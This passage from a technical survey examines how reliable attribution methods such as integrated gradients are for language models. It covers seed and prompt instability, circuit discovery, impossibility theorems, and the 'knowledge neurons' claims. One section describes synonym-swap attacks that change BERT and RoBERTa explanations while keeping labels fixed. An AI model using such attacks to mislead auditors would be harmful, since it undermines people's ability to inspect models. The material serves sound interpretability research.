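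Most current language models have no ReLUs. As Zhang and Wang note, SiLU, GELU and softmax are smooth, and so is normalization except at a vector with zero variance, which is where a path from a zero embedding can start. Scores in these models should therefore be continuous, but they can still change very steeply. Continuity also gives little assurance that scores will stay similar when a word is replaced with a synonym, because the replacement moves the word's embedding a substantial distance.

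### Word swaps that keep the prediction

The best-known attacks on text attributions date from 2022. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for synonyms that change an attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted label:

1. Mask each word in turn and measure how much the attribution changes.
2. Start with the word that changes it most, and look up synonyms with the same part of speech.
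3. Keep the synonym that moves the attribution furthest from the original while the label stays the same.
4. Go on to the next word until the number of replacements reaches a limit.

In one film review, the search replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage", and the correlation between the old and new integrated gradients scores was only 0.18. In a news story about an air base in Romania, a few swaps brought the correlation to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention were all vulnerable to such swaps, in classifiers that included BERT and RoBERTa.

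These examples are weaker evidence against the attributions than the correlations suggest. One of the swaps in the news story turned "Rumsfeld" into "Clinton", which isn't a synonym, and "wattage" is an odd word for an actor's star power. The search also looks for the worst case, so it reveals little about the effect of ordinary rewording. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) uses language models to find more fluent replacements and accounts for how noticeable each edit is. Its attack still changed attributions more than earlier attacks did.

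Most of these tests hold the model's output fixed. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022), which also covers deletions and misspellings, explains that a change in the output would be a good reason for the attribution to change too. But an unchanged label is weak evidence that the model reached it in the same way. A classifier could give two versions of a review the same label by relying on "excitement" in one and "satisfying" in the other.

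### Rewordings that change the model

Sometimes a paraphrase changes the computation. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tried five wordings of a counting instruction on Llama-3.2-3B, where the correct answer was 10. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced 10. The model's internal state also differed. Just before layer 26, it favoured the digits 10 for two of the wordings and 8 for the other three. An attribution that stayed the same across all five wordings would have missed these differences.

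A user can measure this kind of instability without any attribution. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines paraphrase consistency as the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. For the five counting instructions, the most common answer appears twice, so the consistency is 2/5 = 0.4. When consistency is this low, testing whether the attributions are stable is of little use.

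### Models trained with different seeds

Two training runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that differ internally. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that attributions could rank words differently for text classifiers that differed only in their random initial parameters, even when their predictions matched. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compared more models, fine-tuning CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, with 200 random seeds and selecting 100 models of statistically equal accuracy.

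Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used the same design to find out when seeds matter. They trained 200 models per dataset, kept those that were equally accurate, and used only texts on which all the remaining models agreed. They computed token scores with layer-wise relevance propagation. To measure stability, they correlated each model's scores with the average scores of the other models, then averaged those correlations.

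In the simplest task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and that name determined the label. Stability was almost perfect, and shuffling the words lowered it slightly. When "James" was then replaced with a random word, the absence of "John" became the only sign of the second class, and stability for that class fell to about 0.7. Attributions can only score words that are present, so they have no natural way to show that a missing word is the evidence.

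A value of 0.7 also overstates how well individual models agree, because averaging over many models removes much of the noise from one side of each comparison. If every pair of models is about equally correlated, a correlation of 0.7 with the average implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between two individual models.

Among real tasks, attributions were more stable for sorting abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for separating news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts contain more words that indicate the class. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two tasks also differ in language, text length and the underlying model.

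### The collinearity theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their theorem from May 2026 concerns rankings of features by importance, and it uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
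- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores j above k and another that scores k above j. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it keeps the same order for the model that scores k higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

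The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so what matters is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68 percent of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order of importance in more than 10 percent of the models. On breast cancer data, the order of two nearly interchangeable measurements, a tumour's perimeter and its area, changed 48 percent of the time. But correlation alone did not make the order unstable. In a set of loan records, correlated features differed clearly in importance and their order never changed.

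One remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and report features as tied when the average can't separate them. This gives up completeness and can require many models. Averages over 25 models still reversed the order of perimeter and area about 30 percent of the time. The averaged scores also describe what training tends to produce rather than what the deployed model does.

The theorem applies only partly to language models. Its logic holds for any set of models that disagree about a ranking, but its definitions concern fixed features, such as income in a table of loan applicants, whereas tokens change between prompts. Most users also want to explain one particular model, and a ranking can be faithful to that model and complete without holding for a retrained one. The theorem also doesn't cover attributions that change when a word is replaced with a synonym or when integration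 steps are added.

For text, Caraker and colleagues measured how much attention each token receives in DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. When they fine-tuned it with five seeds, 14.5 percent of adjacent token pairs had a flip rate above 10 percent, which can happen if just one model ranks the pair differently. The average rank correlation for whole sentences was 0.96. When they added random noise to the attention weights instead, 88 percent of pairs exceeded that 10 percent threshold, but noise is a poor substitute for training. "Not" and "bad" were among the unstable pairs in both tests. Caraker and colleagues call these results preliminary and not an extension of the theorem, which is fair because attention is a different kind of score from the ones the theorem covers.

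### Circuits from different prompts

Circuits add another source of instability. Researchers choose a circuit's connections by averaging scores over a sample of prompts and applying a cutoff, so a small change in an average can move a connection across it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this effect in edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the name, year and subject-verb agreement tasks.

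They began with exact patching in GPT-2 Small to measure how much a connection's true effect varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean, but with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. So the model's own behaviour varies, and the approximation adds more variation.

They then repeated the whole circuit search under three kinds of change. For bootstrap resampling, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

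| Change | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, reusing the original prompts gave less stable circuits than writing new ones. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample omits about 37 percent of the prompts and repeats others, so it is less varied than a fresh sample of the same size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have to share about 89 of them to reach 0.8. The bootstrap average was 0.561, far below this threshold.

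*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found circuits to be much less stable across wordings than the paraphrase result suggests. Wu and colleagues identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written in several sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Templates also affected the circuits in the other two tasks. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, and they averaged over prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide such differences.

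Some researchers argue that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Training models with sparse weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits, didn't solve the problem. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but circuits for unrelated tasks also overlapped more.

Part of the instability under resampling comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared EAP-IG with a version that scores connections by conductance. The circuits found with conductance overlapped across the sets as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more. They also prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as patching, while EAP-IG may not. For example, suppose x goes from 0 to 1, one branch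 squares y₁ = x², and another multiplies y₂ = x by 0.8. Patching y₁ changes the output by 1, and patching y₂ changes it by 0.8. Conductance gives the same two numbers, but EAP-IG's formula gives 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses the order.

Instability can also come from the measure. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit's unfaithfulness, the distance of its faithfulness from 1, rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to about 80 with more. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in behaviour between the two prompts divided by the full model's, so it becomes very large when the full model's behaviour barely changes. If the model's behaviour changes by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.081, unfaithfulness is 80, although the two changes differ by only 0.08.

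Methods that learn their scores also need to be tested across random seeds. Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka attribution with three seeds. Its average circuit performance ratio on the MIB benchmark was 2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. On the harder science questions in Llama, however, the seed used for the main results scored 2.99, while the three-seed average was 2.50. These figures measure the stability of the benchmark score, but two different rankings could have the same score.

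### When methods disagree

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the version of EAP, the way of averaging over prompts, and the replacement values. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of the seven combinations of these settings worked about equally well, with a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20. Yet one circuit of 10 connections shared only three with the most typical circuit, which had 28, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for some of this, because the index would have been only 0.36 even if all ten had matched.

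On the name task, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but this is weaker evidence of instability. Those circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so it isn't surprising that they had little in common.

Token attribution methods must also disagree often. In the deletion tests by Jantsch and colleagues, average attention did well on passages in Llama 3.1, while plain gradients did worse than random scores. This would be very unlikely if the two methods ranked tokens similarly.

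Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, conductance and layer IG split the output of h₁·h₂ differently, and each is correct for the path it follows. But EAP is meant to estimate the result of exact patching, so any difference between the two is an error in EAP. When two methods estimate the same effect and disagree, at least one is wrong, and exact patching can show which.

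### Rerunning the intervention

An unstable attribution may be an accurate report on an unstable model. If a model uses one circuit for "The keys on the cabinet" and another for a longer sentence, scores that differ between the two are doing their job. Comparing attributions with each other can't distinguish this from a faulty method. Repeating the intervention under both conditions can:

| | Intervention effects stay the same | Intervention effects change |
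|---|---|---|
| Attribution stays the same | Both are stable | The attribution missed a change in the model |
| Attribution changes | The attribution is unreliable as a guide to interventions | The model changed, and the attribution may have tracked it |

The |x₁ − x₂| example belongs in the lower left. When the input moves from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99), the score of x₁ goes from −1 to 1. Setting x₁ to 0 raises the output from 0.01 to 1.01 at the first input and to 0.99 at the second. The effect of x₁ has hardly changed, so the instability comes from integrated gradients rather than the function.

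For a language model, the check could go like this:

1. Double the integration steps on both prompts, to rule out numerical error.
2. Compare the target itself, such as the logit difference, and not just the predicted word.
3. List every token or unit that ranks in the top k on either prompt.
4. Ablate or patch each one on both prompts, with the same kind of replacement.
5. See whether the units whose scores rose or fell are the ones whose measured effects did.

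With k = 10, this takes at most 20 interventions per prompt. For gradient estimates of patching, Zhang and Wang's reliability score can help in deciding which other units to check.

Wu and colleagues give one example of such a test across prompts. They took a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, where it promoted singular verbs instead. This is direct evidence that the circuit's role depends on the sentence, but it is a single case. Testing each template's circuit on all the other templates would show how general the problem is.

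Intervening on one unit at a time can miss units that substitute for each other, like "superb" and "wonderful" in the same review. Their order in the ranking may change from run to run without consequence. Removing both at once shows whether the pair matters, and if it does, it is more accurate to report the two words as tied.

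## What an attribution score cannot tell you about behaviour

Suppose "gorgeous" gets a score of 0.9 for a positive verdict on a film review, and the score hardly changes with more integration steps or a paraphrase. The score still doesn't show whether a stronger word in the same place would make the model more confident, because it compares the original review with a baseline, not with a review containing the stronger word.

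Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no complete and linear attribution method can do better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a feature near the actual input. This large family of methods includes integrated gradients (IG) and SHAP.

### Three functions

The problem already appears with a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Take these functions:

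- f(t) = t
- g(t) = 3t up to t = 0.5, and 2 − t after that
- h(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, and 4 − 4t after that

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | IG score | Slope at 1 | Change if t rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| h | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.4 |

The score of g, for instance, is 1, the average of a slope of 3 over half the path and a slope of −1 over the other half. The function f has the same score, although raising t raises f and lowers g. The function h has a score of zero, yet it responds most strongly of the three to a small change in t.

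More integration steps wouldn't help, since these scores are already exact. Another method that satisfies completeness wouldn't help either, because with one feature, any such method must give a score equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

We can build such a function for any score a and any slope s at the input. Start from an output of 0 at the baseline, use a slope of 2a − s up to t = 0.5, and use a slope of s from there on. The average slope is a, whatever s is. The whole function is

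(2a − s) × t + (2s − 2a) × ReLU(t − 0.5)

so a network needs only one ReLU and a direct connection to compute it.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat a question about a model as a hypothesis test. The user names two possible behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", then uses the scores to pick one. Two rates measure how good the test is: the chance of answering "rises" when the output does rise, and the chance of answering "falls" when it falls. Each rate is the worst case over the class of models under consideration.

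Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70 percent of the time has rates of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method can have rates that add up to more than 1.

Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. (The linearity and dummy axioms together imply this.) The proof also needs two assumptions about the setting:

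- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that bend between the input and the baseline, as even small ReLU networks do.
- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. For methods that average over several baselines, at least some of them must.

The argument then goes like this:

1. Choose one function for each behaviour near the input, such as one that rises and one that falls.
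2. Outside the neighbourhood, bend each function until its output at the input minus its output at the baseline equals the same number, a.
3. By completeness and linearity, the feature's score is a in both cases. If the model has other features, add the same functions of them to both models, so that their scores match too.
4. The user sees identical scores, so any test answers "rises" with the same probability p for both models. It is right with probability p for one and 1 − p for the other, and these add up to 1.

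The second assumption suggests moving the baseline closer to the input as a partial remedy. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the scores of f, g and h are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. Apart from rounding, these match the changes in the table, which were measured on the other side of 1. A nearby baseline makes IG a better guide to nearby behaviour, but the score no longer measures the effect of removing the feature.

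The theorem also covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, such as finding a change to a loan application that would reverse a rejection. The other is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. A score of zero would be false reassurance if the model behaved like h.

A feature can affect a model's output even if its average score over a dataset is zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a function on ring-shaped data that depends on a feature whose SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring. The version of SHAP used there fills in missing features independently, which produces points off the ring. The function's values at those points cancel the feature's contribution.

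### Experiments, gradients and repeated queries

The worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments in their preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They plotted ROC curves, which show the share of true cases a test catches at each rate of false alarms. The curves for IG and SHAP were often close to the diagonal, which is the curve for random guessing.

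Plain gradients tended to do better when the question concerned a small region around the input, as the theory predicts. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and its slopes of 1, −1 and −4 give the right answer for f, g and h. This reverses the usual ranking, in which the gradient is the crude method and IG the principled one.

The most direct approach is to change the feature, run the model again and look at the output, which requires no attribution. Evaluating at 1 and 1.1 is enough to tell f from g. Studying many features at once means sampling many points near the input, which is easy with a small tabular model but slow with a large language model. Testing one particular word, however, usually takes only one extra run per replacement.

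*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the models that could have produced a prediction so that those remaining are less able, as a set, to fit random labels. By this definition, a gradient is not informative when the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have any slope at one point and do almost anything a short distance away.

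For example, the function t + 0.01 × sin(1000t) never differs from t by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. The gradient at a single point mostly reflects the sine term. IG from 0 to 1 gives about 1.01, close to the overall slope of 1. Günther and colleagues analyse plain gradients and note that IG might behave differently because its path covers a larger region.

Gradients become informative if their size and rate of change are limited. If the slope at the input is 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the output must keep rising for a distance of at least 0.5. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to be stable throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply such guarantees along with explanations. For a language model, checking the gradient at a few nearby points is feasible but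 doesn't guarantee stability throughout the region.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows only that scores can fail. Its rates are for the worst-case model in a rich class, and a trained model may not bend like g or h between a typical baseline and a typical input. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, but any such average depends on how likely different models are, and nobody knows that distribution for models trained on text.

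The theorem also concerns behaviour near the input, which is different from the effect of resetting a feature to its baseline value. For f, g and h, IG gives that effect exactly. Resetting t to 0 lowers f and g by 1 and leaves h unchanged. With several features, this holds only if they don't interact, and in x₁·x₂ they do.

The experiments used tables and images, where a small change to an income or a pixel makes sense. Text has no small changes of this kind. The slope at the embedding of "gorgeous" describes how the model's output would change if that vector moved slightly, but no word a user could type has the resulting embedding.

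A version of the problem still occurs in text. If a padding token is at t = 0, "gorgeous" is at t = 1 and another word is at t = 1.5, replacing "gorgeous" with the other word raises the output from 1 to 1.5 under f but lowers it to 0.5 under g. The score for "gorgeous" against padding is 1 in both cases, so it can't predict the effect of a third word. This is a good reason to use a counterfactual word as the baseline when the question is about that word.

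A high attribution score is also not evidence that a feature is associated with the correct label, and no study of the model alone can establish that association. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum, another records only the hum, and a model subtracts the second recording from the first to recover the voice. If the voice is 1 and the hum is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2, and IG with a zero baseline gives them scores of 3 and −2. The second score correctly reflects how the model uses the hum, but the hum alone carries no information about the voice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists IG, Shapley values and relevance propagation among the methods that give them nonzero scores.

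### Hidden units

The proof also holds when t is a neuron's activation, because layer IG is complete and linear with respect to the part of the network after the chosen layer. If the activation is 1 on the prompt and 0 on the baseline, a score of 1 doesn't tell us whether amplifying the neuron would raise or lower the target. Conductance has the same limitation because, like layer IG, it gives each unit the change in its own function between baseline and input when the target is a sum of separate functions of the units.

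In steering, researchers multiply a neuron's activation to change what a model writes. A high attribution score makes a neuron a reasonable candidate for steering, but the amplified activation lies outside the range that the score summarises.

The risk of such failures depends on what lies between the unit and the target. A neuron in the last MLP, at the last position, affects a logit difference almost linearly, apart from the final rescaling. Because its slope is nearly constant, its score is also a good guide to the effect of small changes. An early neuron acts through many nonlinear layers, which could produce a bend like the one in g.

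Recent evidence suggests that IG on a language model's hidden layers performs well above chance at a related task. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a suggestion that the author is in the wrong affects a model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma. They kept the written response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small module that edits the residual stream at the middle layer, with one edit per token, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. They used IG to divide the improvement among the edits, increasing all of them together from zero over 16 steps.

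To check the scores, they removed edits one at a time and measured the loss. For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores contained information beyond size. However, including the highest-scoring edits makes a high correlation easier to get.

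These results don't contradict the theorem, because removing an edit returns it to its baseline value instead of changing it slightly. But they show that a worst-case proof is a poor estimate of typical performance. Im and colleagues also use the scores sensibly. High scores on the question's wording and on filler such as indentation gave them a hypothesis about where the model carries the suggestion, and they tested it by patching activations in the original model.

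### Methods trained on the task

One way to avoid the theorem is to drop one of its axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. Matryoshka attribution learns a ranking of units by testing circuits, and Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score changes their sum but not the ranking, so the sum has no meaning.

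Breaking completeness isn't enough to distinguish f from g, though. Subtracting the average from a set of IG scores breaks it but adds no information, so the new scores can't distinguish them either. IG-inputs, which multiplies a unit's average gradient by its total change, isn't complete, yet Arora and colleagues find that it agrees strongly with conductance on the MIB benchmark.

The better argument for Matryoshka attribution is that it follows Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to use "a method that directly optimizes the task". It therefore gets information from interventions that a fixed formula does not involve.

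That information is about the task the method trained on. Arora and colleagues prove that with only one unit, the method's score stays at its starting value of 0. The method would therefore give f, g and h the same score, which is even less informative than IG. This isn't a defect in a method for ranking units, but it shows that a method can escape the theorem and still be unsuitable for questions about local behaviour. To answer such a question, a user would need to train on that question or test the behaviour directly.

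### Matching the question to an intervention

When two methods give different attributions, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which is correct, since the choice comes down to which axioms one prefers. Questions about behaviour are different, because running the model can settle them:

| Question | Does IG answer it? | What to do instead, or as a check |
|---|---|---|
| How does the change from the baseline divide among the tokens or units? | Yes, for the chosen baseline and path | Compare the sum of the scores with the change in the target |
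| What happens without this token or unit? | Only if it doesn't interact with the others | Ablate it and rerun the model |
| Would slightly raising this activation raise the target? | No | Raise and lower it a little, or take the gradient at the input |
| What would a different word do here? | Only if that word is the baseline and there are no interactions | Substitute the word |
| Would amplifying this neuron steer the output? | No | Multiply its activation by several values and compare the text |
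| Does the model ignore this feature? | No, a zero score can hide a strong effect | Vary the feature widely, alone and with others, on many prompts |
| Which units carry the effect of a change in the prompt? | It suggests candidates | Patch their activations from one prompt into the other |
| Are these units enough to produce the behaviour, and does the model need them? | No | Ablate everything else, then ablate only these units |
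| Is this feature associated with the correct label? | No | Measure the association in the data, since no intervention on the model can show it |

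## Knowledge neurons: a claim built on integrated gradients

One of the best-known uses of neuron attribution is searching for the neurons behind individual facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to identify about four neurons per fact in BERT. Changing those neurons changed how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Other researchers have since used the same method to look for neurons tied to social bias, particular languages and cultures, according to *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026). *GKnow* (2026) still uses the original formula, with the same 20 steps, to study gender-related facts and biases.

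Dai and colleagues mostly wrote that these neurons "express" facts, but they also hypothesised that MLPs store facts. Most of the dispute since then has been about this second, stronger claim.

### Finding the neurons

The idea came from earlier work that treats an MLP as a kind of lookup table, in which each neuron detects a pattern and adds its output vector in response. On this view, a few neurons might detect that a prompt is about Ireland's capital and add vectors that favour "Dublin".

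BERT fills in blanks, so the prompts looked like "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the target was the probability of the correct word. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and Dai and colleagues scored the neurons at the position of the blank. For a neuron with activation a, the score is

a × ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂a (αa) dα

where P(αa) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to αa. To find the neurons for one fact, they did the following:

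1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. Score every neuron on every prompt, using 20 steps.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20 percent of the highest score.
4. Across prompts, keep the neurons that passed step 3 on more than a set share of them, initially 70 percent.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to a particular wording. At the 70 percent threshold, a neuron has to pass on at least seven of nine prompts. But Dai and colleagues raised or lowered this threshold for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The average of 4.13 neurons per fact largely results from this adjustment, so it isn't evidence that BERT concentrates each fact in four neurons.

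As written, the formula applies IG-activations with a zero baseline to one neuron at a time. The exact score therefore equals the effect of setting that neuron to zero.

The reported running time suggests that the software did not apply the formula as written. Scoring 36,864 neurons separately on nine prompts with 20 steps would take about 6.6 million passes, but the whole procedure took 13.3 seconds per fact. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together, as layer IG does, would take only 2,160 passes. The next experiment suppresses the chosen neurons, which mostly repeats the measurement that selected them if the scores came from the formula as written. It is a more independent test if they came from layer IG.

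### Suppressing, amplifying and editing

The experiments used 27,738 facts from 34 relations. As a control, Dai and colleagues ran the same selection steps with each neuron's activation as its score:

| Measurement | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer's probability when the neurons are set to 0 | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
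| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

The first two rows are relative changes. A drop of 29 percent would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, so the correct answer may well still rank first. The doubling result is more informative than it looks, because the impossibility theorem shows that a score comparing zero with the actual activation can't guarantee what happens beyond that activation.

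The control shows that high activation is a poor way to identify the neurons tied to a particular fact, since the most active neurons were often the same for unrelated facts. It doesn't show that the integral was necessary, because the comparison didn't include gradient times activation or plain ablation.

The chosen neurons also responded to text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, with random words masked. This shows that the neurons weren't tied to the original templates. However, a neuron that activates whenever the masked word should be a city could produce a similar gap, because the masked words in the subject-only texts could be any words.

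To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the output vector of each of the fact's knowledge neurons, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The model's answer changed in 48.5 percent of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4 percent. When they edited the same number of random neurons instead, these rates were 4.7 percent and 0 percent.

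This control is weak because a random neuron may be nearly inactive on the prompt, so changing its output vector would have little effect. Editing any strongly active neuron might push the model toward the new word, even if that neuron had nothing to do with the old one. A fairer control would use neurons whose activations are similar to those of the knowledge neurons.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts. The effect was measured with perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the correct words. Erasing places of birth raised perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996 for that relation, but only from 120.3 to 121.6 for other relations. Erasing work locations affected other relations more, with perplexity rising 141.2 percent for that relation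 and 10.1 percent for the others.

### Influence, necessity and storage

These results can support three different claims about a neuron, and each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The neuron influences the answer | Changing its activation changes the answer's probability more than changing comparable neurons does |
| The neuron is necessary for the answer | Without it, the model stops giving the answer, however the question is worded, and no other neurons take over |
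| The neuron stores the fact | The fact enters the residual stream through this neuron's weights, and changing those weights changes the fact wherever the model uses it, while sparing other facts |

Dai and colleagues have good evidence that knowledge neurons influence BERT's answers. They don't show that the neurons are necessary, because they report the average fall in probability and not how often BERT lost the answer. The editing results are relevant to whether the neurons store facts, but a 34.4 percent success rate on the edited prompts is little evidence of whether the new fact holds in other prompts.

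A neuron can be necessary for an answer without storing any information about it. Suppose a neuron detects that a prompt asks for a capital city, and later layers need this signal to retrieve "Dublin". Removing the neuron would remove the answer, even though the neuron contains no information about Ireland. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar neurons, which are specific to a relation rather than to any one subject. Switching off more of them makes the model get more of that relation's facts wrong, and sometimes improves its answers about other relations.

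### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the procedure to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They built 1,000 sentences for each of 283 determiner-noun combinations and used the same 20 percent cutoff and adjustable threshold to search for neurons.

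The search found one neuron for plurals and another for singulars. The plural neuron appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". The singular neuron appeared for at least three-quarters of the combinations with "this" or "that" and for none with "these" or "those". Both were in BERT's upper layers, where the knowledge neurons also cluster.

Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that weren't part of the search, including "two", "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often appears with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

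The effect on BERT's choices was small. Suppressing the neurons reduced the share of sentences in which the model preferred the correct determiner from 100 to 94.8 percent. In three related sets of sentences, the share fell by between 2.0 and 2.7 points. So these neurons influence the choice but are rarely necessary for it. Editing knowledge neurons also often fails to change the facts a model gives. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in two other models, where between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of edits succeeded, depending on the model and dataset.

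They then tested whether edited facts behave like knowledge. These tests used ROME, a later method that edits MLP weights in a different way, so they don't directly measure edits to knowledge neurons. There were two tests:

- **Symmetry.** After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The data contained 937 facts about capitals.
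- **Synonymy.** After an edit that moves the philosopher Anaxagoras to the field of linguistics, the model should call him a linguist. There were 568 facts of this kind.

ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt in at least 96 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and in all cases in LLaMA-2 7B, but its symmetry and synonymy scores were much lower. In one example, the edited GPT-2 XL gave Rome as Canada's capital but still wrote "Rome is the capital of Italy".

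Niu and colleagues argue from these results that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The grammar result shows that the procedure isn't specific to facts, so calling its output "knowledge neurons" assumes what the procedure was meant to establish. But it doesn't rule out stored facts, since a network could hold facts and grammatical patterns in the same kind of unit. The symmetry test is also ambiguous, because a model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, and editing one would then leave the other unchanged. The synonymy failures are harder to reconcile with stored facts, because working in linguistics and being a linguist are nearly the same fact in the same direction.

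### A replication in GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) repeated the attribution in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh set the 20 neurons with the highest attributions to zero. The correct answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas it should have fallen if these neurons carried the facts. The probability rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, hardly changed on two and fell by 2.1 points on one.

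Eight neurons also each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whatever the fact was about. Balogh interprets them as routing neurons, which adjust the prediction according to how predictable the text is and often push toward common words such as "the". On this interpretation, they get high integrated gradients scores because they influence the prediction, not because they store the fact.

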